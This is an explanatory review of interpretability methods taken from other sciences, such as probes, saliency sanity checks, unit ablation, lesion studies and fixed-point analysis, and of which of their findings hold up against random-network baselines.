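# Tools borrowed from other sciences to interpret neural networks: what has held up and what has not

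## What is borrowed, and how a result can mislead

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. The network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers tuned by an automatic procedure, and nobody can say offhand what any one of them is for. Researchers have taken many of their methods from older sciences: the recording and lesioning of single cells from electrophysiology, fixed points from dynamical systems theory, phase transitions from statistical physics, mutual information from information theory, pattern decoding from brain imaging, interventions from causal inference, and Fourier analysis and sparse coding from signal processing. Some of these tools revealed facts about networks that have held up for years, while others produced patterns that would have appeared whatever the network had learned.

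### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs on example data are close to the desired ones, and the weights then stay fixed. The numbers the units output are called activations, and they change with each input to the network.

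A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. Modern language models are transformers, in which attention layers carry information from one token position to another. The vector for "bat" might begin with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector at every position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream and often measure it.

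Researchers have far more access to a neural network than to a brain. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages. Researchers can record every unit's response to millions of inputs without adding noise. They can inspect the weights, while neuroscientists still struggle to map which cells connect, let alone how strongly. They can ablate a unit (remove its output or replace it with a constant), force it to any value, or replace part of the network with a version rewritten by hand. Two laboratories can study the same network. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, also reuse the same weights at every position, so early vision in one much-studied network, InceptionV1, has only about 1,000 distinct units. Olah compares this with some 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human cortex.

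*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2019) points out that machine learning and neuroscience both study systems that transform a stimulus through several stages, and both need to work out what the resulting representations contain. Neuroscientists had already spent decades developing methods for tables with one row per stimulus and one column per neuron. An artificial network yields the same kind of table, larger and cleaner than any from a brain, so the same methods can be applied to it. Principal component analysis, a typical example, finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Keeping only the first few directions gives a short description of the data, which may or may not retain what matters for a given question.

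A borrowed method will return a number or a picture whether or not its assumptions hold for the network, so the findings need sorting into three kinds. A *durable insight* is a finding that made checkable predictions, passed later independent tests and still stands. An *artifact* is a pattern that comes from the method, the architecture or the data rather than from what the network learned to compute. *False confidence* is treating a measurement as proof of a stronger claim than it supports, and it is harder to catch because the measurement itself is correct. These labels apply to findings rather than tools, since the same tool can produce all three, sometimes in the same paper.

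### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) reported the best-known artifact in brain imaging in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. This kind of scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each. The analysis compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest, and counted the voxel as active if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than once in a thousand tries. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels met this threshold, and several of them formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the salmon's brain cavity.

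The number of tests largely explains this. At a threshold of one in a thousand, 8,064 tests on pure noise should give about eight false positives. These tend to cluster, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals and the software also blurs the image. The remedy is a correction for multiple comparisons, which makes the threshold stricter to allow for the number of tests. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues tried two less severe corrections, and no voxel remained significant under either, even when they relaxed the error rate from 0.05 to 0.25.

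Statisticians already knew all this, and every major imaging package included such corrections. Yet in the journal paper that followed the 2009 poster, Bennett and colleagues found that 193 of 260 brain-imaging studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had used one, as had 42 of 68 in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize. Scientific American's blog post on the award, *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, credits the study with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

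Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, did the equivalent for language models. They gave BERT, an early transformer, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence to get one vector per sentence at every layer. They then correlated each principal component of these vectors at each layer with whether the review was positive or negative, and some of the correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, to tell positive from negative, and it beat chance on sentences outside its training set.

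Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations. Like the salmon's voxels, they come from many tests and weak effects, and Méloux and colleagues left the correction out on purpose to show what an uncorrected analysis returns. The probe's success remains after the correction because it isn't due to chance. A network with random weights still gives each word its own vector, and enough of that information survives the random layers for a probe trained on labelled examples to pick up which words go with bad reviews. The probe has therefore measured something true about the activations, but nothing that BERT learned.

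### The random-network null

Guessing, then, is too low a bar for a probe. A fairer one is the same probe on the same architecture with random weights, and Méloux and colleagues turn that comparison into a significance test for any method. Choose a statistic, such as probe accuracy, and compute it on the trained network. Give the architecture fresh random weights, repeat the entire analysis and compute the statistic again. Do this B times. Then

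p = (1 + number of randomized networks with a result at least as extreme) / (B + 1).

Suppose a probe scores 80% on the trained network, and three of 20 randomized networks reach 80% or more. Then p = (3 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 4/21, or about 0.19, which is too high to distinguish the trained network from the randomized ones. Because one is added to both counts, p can never be zero. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the customary 0.05. With 100, it is about 0.0099. The test is valid for any number of randomized networks, but using more allows finer distinctions.

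When the test was run on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, with 100 randomized copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. But the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones on any layer, although the gap between them widened in the later layers. This measurement, with this much data, is therefore no evidence that BERT learned anything about sentiment, though it doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing. Sparse autoencoders and causal methods have also produced plausible explanations of random networks.

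Full randomization is one of several baselines, and each tests something different. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomizing only the layers above them isolates what those layers add. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe would fit even arbitrary labels. A badly matched baseline can also reverse a conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied circuits, which are sets of components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. It measured how often two defensible analyses of the same behaviour disagree, and compared that with how often randomly drawn circuits disagree. Across all circuit sizes together, the real circuits looked less stable, with 73% of pairs disagreeing against 68% for random ones. But a random draw of 1,000 connections or more touches all 156 components of the model, so such draws all support the same claim and cannot disagree. With size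 held fixed, the real circuits were more stable than the random ones, with 27% of pairs disagreeing against 38% or 42%, depending on how finely the claim divided up the model.

### An early use: saliency maps

Interpretability had a version of this baseline by 2018. A saliency map marks which pixels mattered for a network's decision. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if each pixel changed slightly. More elaborate methods give cleaner maps, and researchers often chose among them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, from the top layer down, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network to memorize randomly shuffled image labels with better than 95% accuracy, then compared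 its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, as did the related Guided GradCAM. Guided BackProp's maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Methods that multiply the gradient by the image fell in between. The outline of a bird remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers were scrambled, because the image is part of the product, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately.

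The saliency maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing routine that uses no neural network. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the architecture. In a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. That pattern stays the same across a uniform patch and changes at an edge, so edges appear in the map even when the weights are random. People also find edges meaningful. Morcos and Leavitt (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, treat saliency maps as a prime example of attractive pictures that make people feel they understand a network, whether or not the pictures are faithful to it. They cite user studies in which the maps did little or nothing to help people predict what a network would do.

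Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images in the 2018 tests were too easy. A picture of a handwritten digit contains one object in the middle, so a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one could both highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the right answer lies somewhere less obvious. In one, they pasted together two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided BackProp passed this test, marking only the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the random one.

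In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found faults in the test itself. A map scores well if it changes when layers are randomized, so a map of random noise gets nearly the best possible score. They also noted that randomizing the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot recover it, and a faithful map *should* keep that region blank. This argument weakens as the randomization nears the bottom layer, and Guided BackProp's maps had not changed even there. Still, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the pixels that each map ranked highest and measured how much the network's score fell.

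Both critiques accept the premise of the 2018 test, that a map which does not depend on the network cannot explain it. But they show that the test is not a reliable way to rank methods, since a method can fail because of the task or pass because its maps are noisy.

### Four ways of going wrong

Méloux and colleagues separate four kinds of error that often go together under the name of fragility. Their scheme starts from three choices that every analysis makes, knowingly or not: which explanations to admit, which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, and how to score a wrong answer. For each admissible explanation e this gives an average error,

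L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the answer that e gives to q),

where D is the penalty for a mismatch. The best explanation is the one with the lowest L.

Estimation error arises because researchers compute L from a limited sample and under particular settings. If they test a probe for a property that the activations do not contain, using 100 new sentences, half of them positive, the probe will score 60% or better by luck about one time in 35. Someone who tries 35 such properties should therefore expect about one to look readable. The salmon result is an example of this error. The remedies are more data, repeated runs and a correction for the number of tests.

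Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits badly. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A researcher who allows only explanations that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold can match at most three of the four input combinations, however much data they collect. The lowest L then stays high, but analysts see this only if they report how well their explanation fits.

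Sometimes several incompatible explanations fit equally well. An explanation is *identifiable* if the available evidence singles it out, which in these terms means that exactly one admissible explanation reaches the lowest L, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. Méloux and colleagues give a small network in which no explanation is identifiable. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation here is a circuit, meaning the units that are kept while the rest are set to 0. The output always equals X whether the circuit is A alone, B alone, or both. Preferring small circuits still leaves a tie between A and B, which play identical roles. Ablation doesn't break the tie either. Removing A or B alone doesn't change the output, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may decide that neither unit matters.

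A new kind of intervention can distinguish these circuits. If we force A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the A-only circuit in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. We know which interventions to try in this example, but finding them is an open problem in a large network, whose redundant pathways may depend on context. Until someone finds them, a paper that presents the A-only circuit as *the* mechanism gives readers false confidence, even though all its measurements are correct.

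The remaining error is to measure one quantity and make a claim about another. For example, a probe shows that a property can be read from the activations, and researchers conclude that the network uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same gap in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it. Intervening on the system does not close the gap alone. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they permanently destroy the region, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The silencing experiment correctly measured an effect on singing, but much of that effect came from the sudden disruption of downstream circuits,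 so it did not show what the region itself contributes.

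## Recording and removing single units, from 2012

Electrophysiologists have for decades combined silencing parts of the brain, as in the finch, with recording from neurons. To record, an experimenter places an electrode beside a neuron, presents stimuli that differ in one respect, such as the angle of a bar of light, and counts the electrical pulses the neuron fires at each angle. A plot of the counts against the angle is the neuron's tuning curve, and a sharp peak suggests that the neuron detects bars at that angle. To find out whether the animal needs the neuron, the experimenter destroys or silences it, usually along with its neighbours, and watches for a change in behaviour.

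Both halves carry over to artificial networks almost unchanged. Researchers show a network thousands of images, note what one unit outputs for each, then fix that output at zero and see what the network gets wrong. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that reduces a unit's tuning to one number:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

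μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class of image that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average across all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. One that responds only to dogs scores 1, and one that responds equally to everything scores 0. The index can miss a lot of information. Suppose a unit's averages on ten classes are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. It distinguishes all ten classes, yet it scores only (10 − 5)/(10 + 5), or 0.33.

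### Face units and object detectors

Some neuroscientists have conjectured that the brain contains "grandmother neurons", which respond to a single category or even a single person. That idea inspired *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011), presented at a conference in 2012. Le, Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct unlabeled still frames from 10 million YouTube videos. They then tested each unit as a face detector, counting an image as a face if the unit's output passed a threshold. The best unit was right on 81.7% of 37,000 test images, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face".

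The best of many units can beat guessing by luck, so guessing is too weak a baseline. Le and colleagues also tested 100,000 simple filters drawn at random from the training images, and the best reached 74% accuracy. When they retrained the network without the frames in which face-detection software found a face, its best unit reached only 72.5%. The face unit's extra accuracy therefore came from the faces in the data, not from the architecture.

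Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, found something similar in networks that had learned to name scenes. Some of the units detected objects, although nobody had taught the networks about objects. At that stage people had to inspect the images that excited each unit and decide what they had in common. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the job. They assembled images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image positions, and marked the places where it did so. They then scored the overlap with each concept:

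IoU = (pixels covered by both the unit and the concept) / (pixels covered by either).

A unit counted as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels cannot score more than 0.1 on a concept that covers 5% of them. Human raters were a better check. Among units that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the highest layer tested, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the lowest layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

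Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Earlier work had claimed that single units were no more interpretable, and with so many concepts to choose from, any direction in activation space might match one. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of 256 units, which replaces each unit with a random mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and the next layer could undo it and classify every image exactly as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training therefore produced the match between units and concepts, and the scoring procedure alone doesn't create it. The test doesn't show whether the network relies on those units.

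### Selective units and important units

Morcos and colleagues studied that question in three networks. One classified handwritten digits, one classified small photographs in ten categories (the CIFAR-10 dataset), and one classified larger photographs in 1,000 categories (ImageNet). They removed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error rose. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should raise the error most. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in error was 0.095, close to none. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to raise the error less, mostly because of a pattern in the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units raised the error no more than removing unselective ones.

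Morcos and colleagues also found that networks forced to memorize shuffled labels lost accuracy faster under ablation than networks trained on the real labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. They concluded that research built around highly selective units might be misleading, and that such units might even harm performance. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

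Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing one unit can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The small overall change is unsurprising, because a loss of 23 points on one class in 365 lowers overall accuracy by only about 0.06 points. Like Morcos and colleagues, they found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much its removal reduced overall accuracy, though it was a good guide to the loss on the class that suffered most.

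The worst-hit of 365 classes will always lose some accuracy by chance, so that measure slightly overstates every unit's importance. But chance would not explain which classes were affected. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. The total size of a unit's weights predicted both kinds of damage. This partly answers a question Barrett and colleagues raised later that year, about what predicts a unit's importance if selectivity doesn't.

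In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ranked units by importance on one set of images and tested them on another, to reduce the risk of choosing units that only seemed important by chance. In a layer of 512 units, the four that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%, while accuracy over all classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. With the top 20 kept and the other 492 removed, ski-resort accuracy was 77.7%. The other classes followed the same pattern on average.

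Units in image generators can be tested more directly, because the effect of removing one appears in the picture. *GAN Dissection*, published in 2018, introduced the approach, and the 2020 paper measured it on a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing the 20 units most closely associated with trees reduced the area of trees by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees would have hidden. Forcing 20 "door" units on at a chosen spot on a building added a door in a matching style, but doing so at the same strength in the sky or on a tree almost never produced one. So these units control what the network draws, but other units also contribute to trees, and the surroundings determine whether a door appears.

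The two sets of results are compatible. A unit's selectivity helps predict which outputs depend on it, but is of little help in predicting how much the unit matters overall. Neither set shows that a network *needs* selective units because, as Morcos and Leavitt point out, ablation only tests a network that has already learned to rely on the units it has. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they avoided this problem by penalizing class selectivity during training, and the results gave them further reason to doubt its importance.

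### Lesions in a microprocessor

None of these experiments could be checked against a known answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead studied the MOS 6502, a chip whose workings are in the textbooks. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. They used an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated starting up each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as a "behaviour". They lesioned a transistor by fixing it in the "on" state, and counted a game as lost if its first picture never appeared.

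Of the lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped just one. (The published counts add up to one transistor too many.) Each transistor is part of some general-purpose component, such as a circuit for adding binary digits, and a lesion stops a game if starting that game requires the component. No transistor is specific to *Donkey Kong*, though in a brain, a cell whose loss abolished a single behaviour might seem to be responsible for that behaviour. Testing a fourth game could have changed which transistors looked specific.

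The tuning curves were also misleading. Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor turned on as a nerve impulse, then plotted the rate of these impulses against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, some with a single clear peak, but none of the five whose curves they published was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably appeared because both the transistors' activity and the picture differed between stages of the game.

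They tried several other methods from neuroscience, which found some true facts about the chip. Some patterns of activity across the whole chip followed its clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. An analysis of which regions' activity predicts activity elsewhere correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but it missed that the accumulator also affects the registers. No method recovered the organization that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out and stores the result, using adders built from logic gates, which are built from transistors.

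Engineers designed the chip with little redundancy, so 44% of single lesions stopped every game, whereas removing one unit from a trained image classifier seldom changes its overall accuracy. Still, the problem with the lesion experiment was largely the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses many functions at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the chip were made to repeat a single operation. For image classifiers, measuring the loss of accuracy on one class at a time is a step in that direction.

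### Redundancy and self-repair

A lesion can also make an important component look useless. Suppose unit A passes on the evidence x for some answer. A later unit, B, outputs ReLU(x − A), which is whatever part of x is missing from A. The network's output is A + B. With x = 1, the possible lesions give:

| Removed | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
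| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If unit B fully makes up for the loss of unit A, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Recording would not reveal B's role either, because B is inactive while A is working. If B made up only half the shortfall, removing A would lower the output from 1 to 0.5, and an experimenter would underestimate A's normal contribution by half. Testing units in pairs would solve this toy case, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples.

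Language models do something similar. Rushing and Nanda (2024), whose work Hu and colleagues discuss, removed attention heads, the separate parts of an attention layer, and found that later components partly made up for the loss. This effect, called self-repair, varies in extent from one input to the next. The later components respond to the altered activations they receive, while the model's weights stay fixed, so it learns nothing new.

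Suddenly silencing the brain region in the zebra finch exaggerated its importance for song, whereas self-repair in a network immediately makes a component look less important. Ablation can also cause disruption like the finch's in a network, because later layers may receive combinations of activations that never occurred in training. The amount of damage also depends on the replacement value. Morcos and colleagues were surprised to find that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero.

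The closest equivalent of the finch's recovery is continuing to train a network after removing some of its units. Bau and colleagues cite studies of network compression that removed many units and restored overall accuracy by retraining. Ablation alone shows which units the network currently depends on, but retraining is needed to test whether it can learn to work without them.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) uses an idealized model to show that, because of redundancy, a component can matter even when removing it has no effect. It also shows that activation patching, a refinement that swaps in an activation from another input, measures a different quantity from ablation and can disagree with it even without measurement noise.

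*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit in a language model that distinguished function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Removing the unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a measure of prediction error. But many units carried the same distinction. Removing the direction that represented it, which removed it from all of them at once, did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. The model therefore used the distinction without depending on that unit. Some units also respond to several unrelated things, which is another reason to look for directions instead of single units.

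Disabling a component can also have no effect because the model does not use it, rather than because other components compensate. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026) studies a model trained on gene activity in individual cells. Disabling the attention heads that best matched known relationships between genes had no effect on its ability to predict the results of altering a gene. The paper attributes this to information spread throughout the network, but the result would have been the same if those heads resembled gene regulation without contributing to the predictions.

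### Localizers from brain imaging

Brain regions with the same function lie in slightly different places in different people. Imaging researchers therefore begin with a *functional localizer*, a short scan that finds the region in each person by comparing the brain's responses to two kinds of stimulus. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists localizers among the neuroscience methods that interpretability could adopt.

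Units selective for a category can matter to a vision network's performance. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, studied networks trained without labels. These networks contained units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words, and removing each group impaired recognition differently.

Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, used a localizer on 35 trained vision networks and 20 with random weights. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more strongly to faces than to every other category by a wide statistical margin. All the trained networks had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes, and none of the random networks had all three. With a looser threshold, some units in random networks counted as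 selective, but their preferences did not reliably hold for new images. So selectivity found this way passes the random-network test if the threshold is strict.

The resemblance to the brain was more limited. Across 515 photographs, the responses of the face region in one person correlated at about 0.98 with those in another, after correction for noise. The correlation for face units in the best network was 0.32 lower. These units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and a second standard localizer selected very different units. Removing the selective units barely affected how well the rest of the layer predicted brain activity. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance for a task, but the study tested how removing units affected predictions of brain scans, not the networks' own performance.

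### Unit-level claims in 2026

Recent work increasingly defines selectivity by what a component does. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) counts an attention head as selective only if removing it hurts performance on the task of interest more than on matched control tasks. How strongly the head responds to the relevant words is not part of the definition.

A component can pass such a test and still be dispensable. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features, which are directions rather than single units, in the language model GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Removing a feature for one name reduced the model's preference for that name by 0.67 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) where the name was the right answer, and had almost no effect elsewhere. With the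 top five features removed together, the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time.

Researchers can also know that a component matters without knowing what it does. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of factual recall. Researchers had located layers of a language model that carry facts, but editing those layers did not reliably change the facts as they expected.

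When a neuron does have a narrow job, a well-controlled ablation can still show it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that solves Sudoku puzzles, using 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit left. For the cell the model was about to fill, replacing the output of the associated final-layer neuron or neurons with their average lowered the probability of the correct digit by 0.59. The score for the other cell rose slightly, so the ablation had not simply damaged the model's ability to solve puzzles. Since activations in the middle layers already ranked the correct digit first, the final-layer neuron's contribution is to commit the model to filling that particular cell.

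## Fixed points and belief states from dynamical systems, from 2013

Recording and ablation study a network one part at a time. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how pendulums, planets and populations change over time, treats all the activations together as a single moving point and asks where the point goes. Researchers first applied it to recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time. At each step, a recurrent network combines its current state h, a vector with one activation per unit, with the next token's vector x:

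h_next = F(h, x).

F uses the same weights at every step, so we can ask the same questions about the network that we would ask about a pendulum, such as whether and where it comes to rest and how long the effect of a push lasts.

### Fixed points and memory

A fixed point is a state that a system's update leaves unchanged, like a pendulum hanging straight down at rest. Close to a fixed point, a system usually behaves almost like a linear one, which is much easier to analyse, even if it can behave in complicated ways farther away. David Sussillo and Omri Barak used this fact in *Opening the Black Box* (2013) to build a procedure for analysing trained recurrent networks.

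The procedure begins with a search for states that barely change when the input is zero. The weights stay frozen while an optimizer adjusts h to minimize

q = |h − F(h, 0)|² / N,

where N is the number of units, so q is the average squared change per unit. Researchers repeat the search from many starting states, typically ones that the network visits on real data. A minimum where q is exactly zero is a fixed point. One where q is merely tiny is a place where the state moves very slowly, and over the length of a text the two can be hard to tell apart.

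Researchers then linearize the network near a fixed point, where a small displacement Δh becomes roughly J Δh after one step. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each unit's next value would change if each unit's current value changed slightly. Along an eigenvector of J, each step multiplies the displacement by a number, the eigenvalue λ, so after t steps the displacement is λ^t times its original size. It fades if |λ| is below 1 and grows if |λ| is above 1. A negative λ makes the displacement reverse direction at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes it spiral. Each of these patterns is called a mode.

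Setting |λ|^t equal to e^(−t/τ) converts an eigenvalue into a memory span:

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||.

The time constant τ is the number of steps a displacement takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. For λ = 0.999, ln λ is about −0.0010, so τ is about 1,000 steps. For λ = 0.9, ln λ is about −0.105, so τ is about 9.5 steps. The eigenvalues differ by only about 0.1, but after 175 steps the mode with λ = 0.999 retains 84% of a displacement, while the mode with λ = 0.9 retains about a hundred-millionth.

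### A line of fixed points in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the procedure to networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on each of three collections of reviews. Their main example is an LSTM, a popular recurrent design, trained on Yelp reviews.

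The activations of single units looked impossible to interpret, but two or three principal components captured about 90% of the variation in the network's state over 1,000 test reviews. The states of untrained LSTMs spread over many more dimensions, so the concentration came from training. Principal component analysis can create some patterns by itself, but that would not explain this difference. Along the leading components, positive and negative words moved the state in opposite directions, while neutral words hardly moved it.

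This suggested a line attractor, a continuous row of fixed points. The state stays wherever the last input pushed it, like a bead on a level wire, so its position can store a running total. Sebastian Seung had used the idea in 1996 to explain how the brain holds the eyes still.

The hypothesis makes four predictions. The fixed points should lie along a line parallel to the readout weights, which turn the final state into a verdict. Each fixed point should attract nearby states, but shifts along the line should hardly fade. Positive and negative words should have clearly separable effects on the state. And the network should carry those effects forward along the line.

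Maheswaranathan and colleagues found about 500 states with q below 10⁻⁸, meaning that each unit typically changes by less than 0.0001. These states lay along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights. Without input, the network's state almost stopped moving within a few steps. The slowest mode retained information for about 1,000 tokens, and the next two for about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so only a few modes can carry information from its beginning to its end.

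To test the predictions about words, they used the linear approximation. The effect of a word x on the slowest mode, k tokens later, is about

λ^k r (ℓ · J_in x).

Here J_in x is the word's immediate effect on the state, ℓ (the left eigenvector) determines how much of that effect enters the slow mode, and r (the right eigenvector) is the direction in which the mode then moves the state. The product ℓ · J_in x was close to zero for neutral words and had opposite signs for positive and negative ones. At every fixed point, r pointed largely along the line and was much more closely aligned with it than random directions were.

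So the network mostly counts good and bad words. Consistent with this, a simple classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on the Yelp reviews, against the LSTM's 95.1%. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all four recurrent networks. The gap on Yelp may come from phrases such as "not bad", which the line attractor does not explain. The linear approximation was also off by about 10% at each step. These errors accumulated, and a version of the network that ran entirely on the approximation classified reviews much worse.

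Maheswaranathan and colleagues found the same arrangement in nearly every combination of network and dataset, although one simple network trained on Yelp reviews also had an unstable oscillation. They compared trained and untrained networks on how widely the states spread, but not on the line of fixed points. Still, the slowest direction in a network with random weights seems unlikely to align with the sentiment of words.

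### Why an ordinary transformer needs a loop

Fixed-point analysis does not carry over directly to an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights. Layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 would leave unchanged, so there is no single F whose fixed points can be found. Raising an eigenvalue to a power also no longer makes sense. If one layer halves a displacement and the next doubles it, the first eigenvalue alone would suggest that the displacement dies out and the second that it grows without limit, but the two layers together preserve it exactly.

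Following the activations from token to token does not solve the problem, because each token's activations start from a new word vector and depend, through attention, on all the earlier positions, not just on the final state at the previous position.

Looped transformers restore the missing condition by sending the activations through the same stack of layers several times, so one pass through the stack can serve as F. Developers use loops to get more computation from the same number of weights.

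In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 loops on 256 mathematical word problems. They measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. The outputs settled quickly in Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama, but kept drifting in Ouro.

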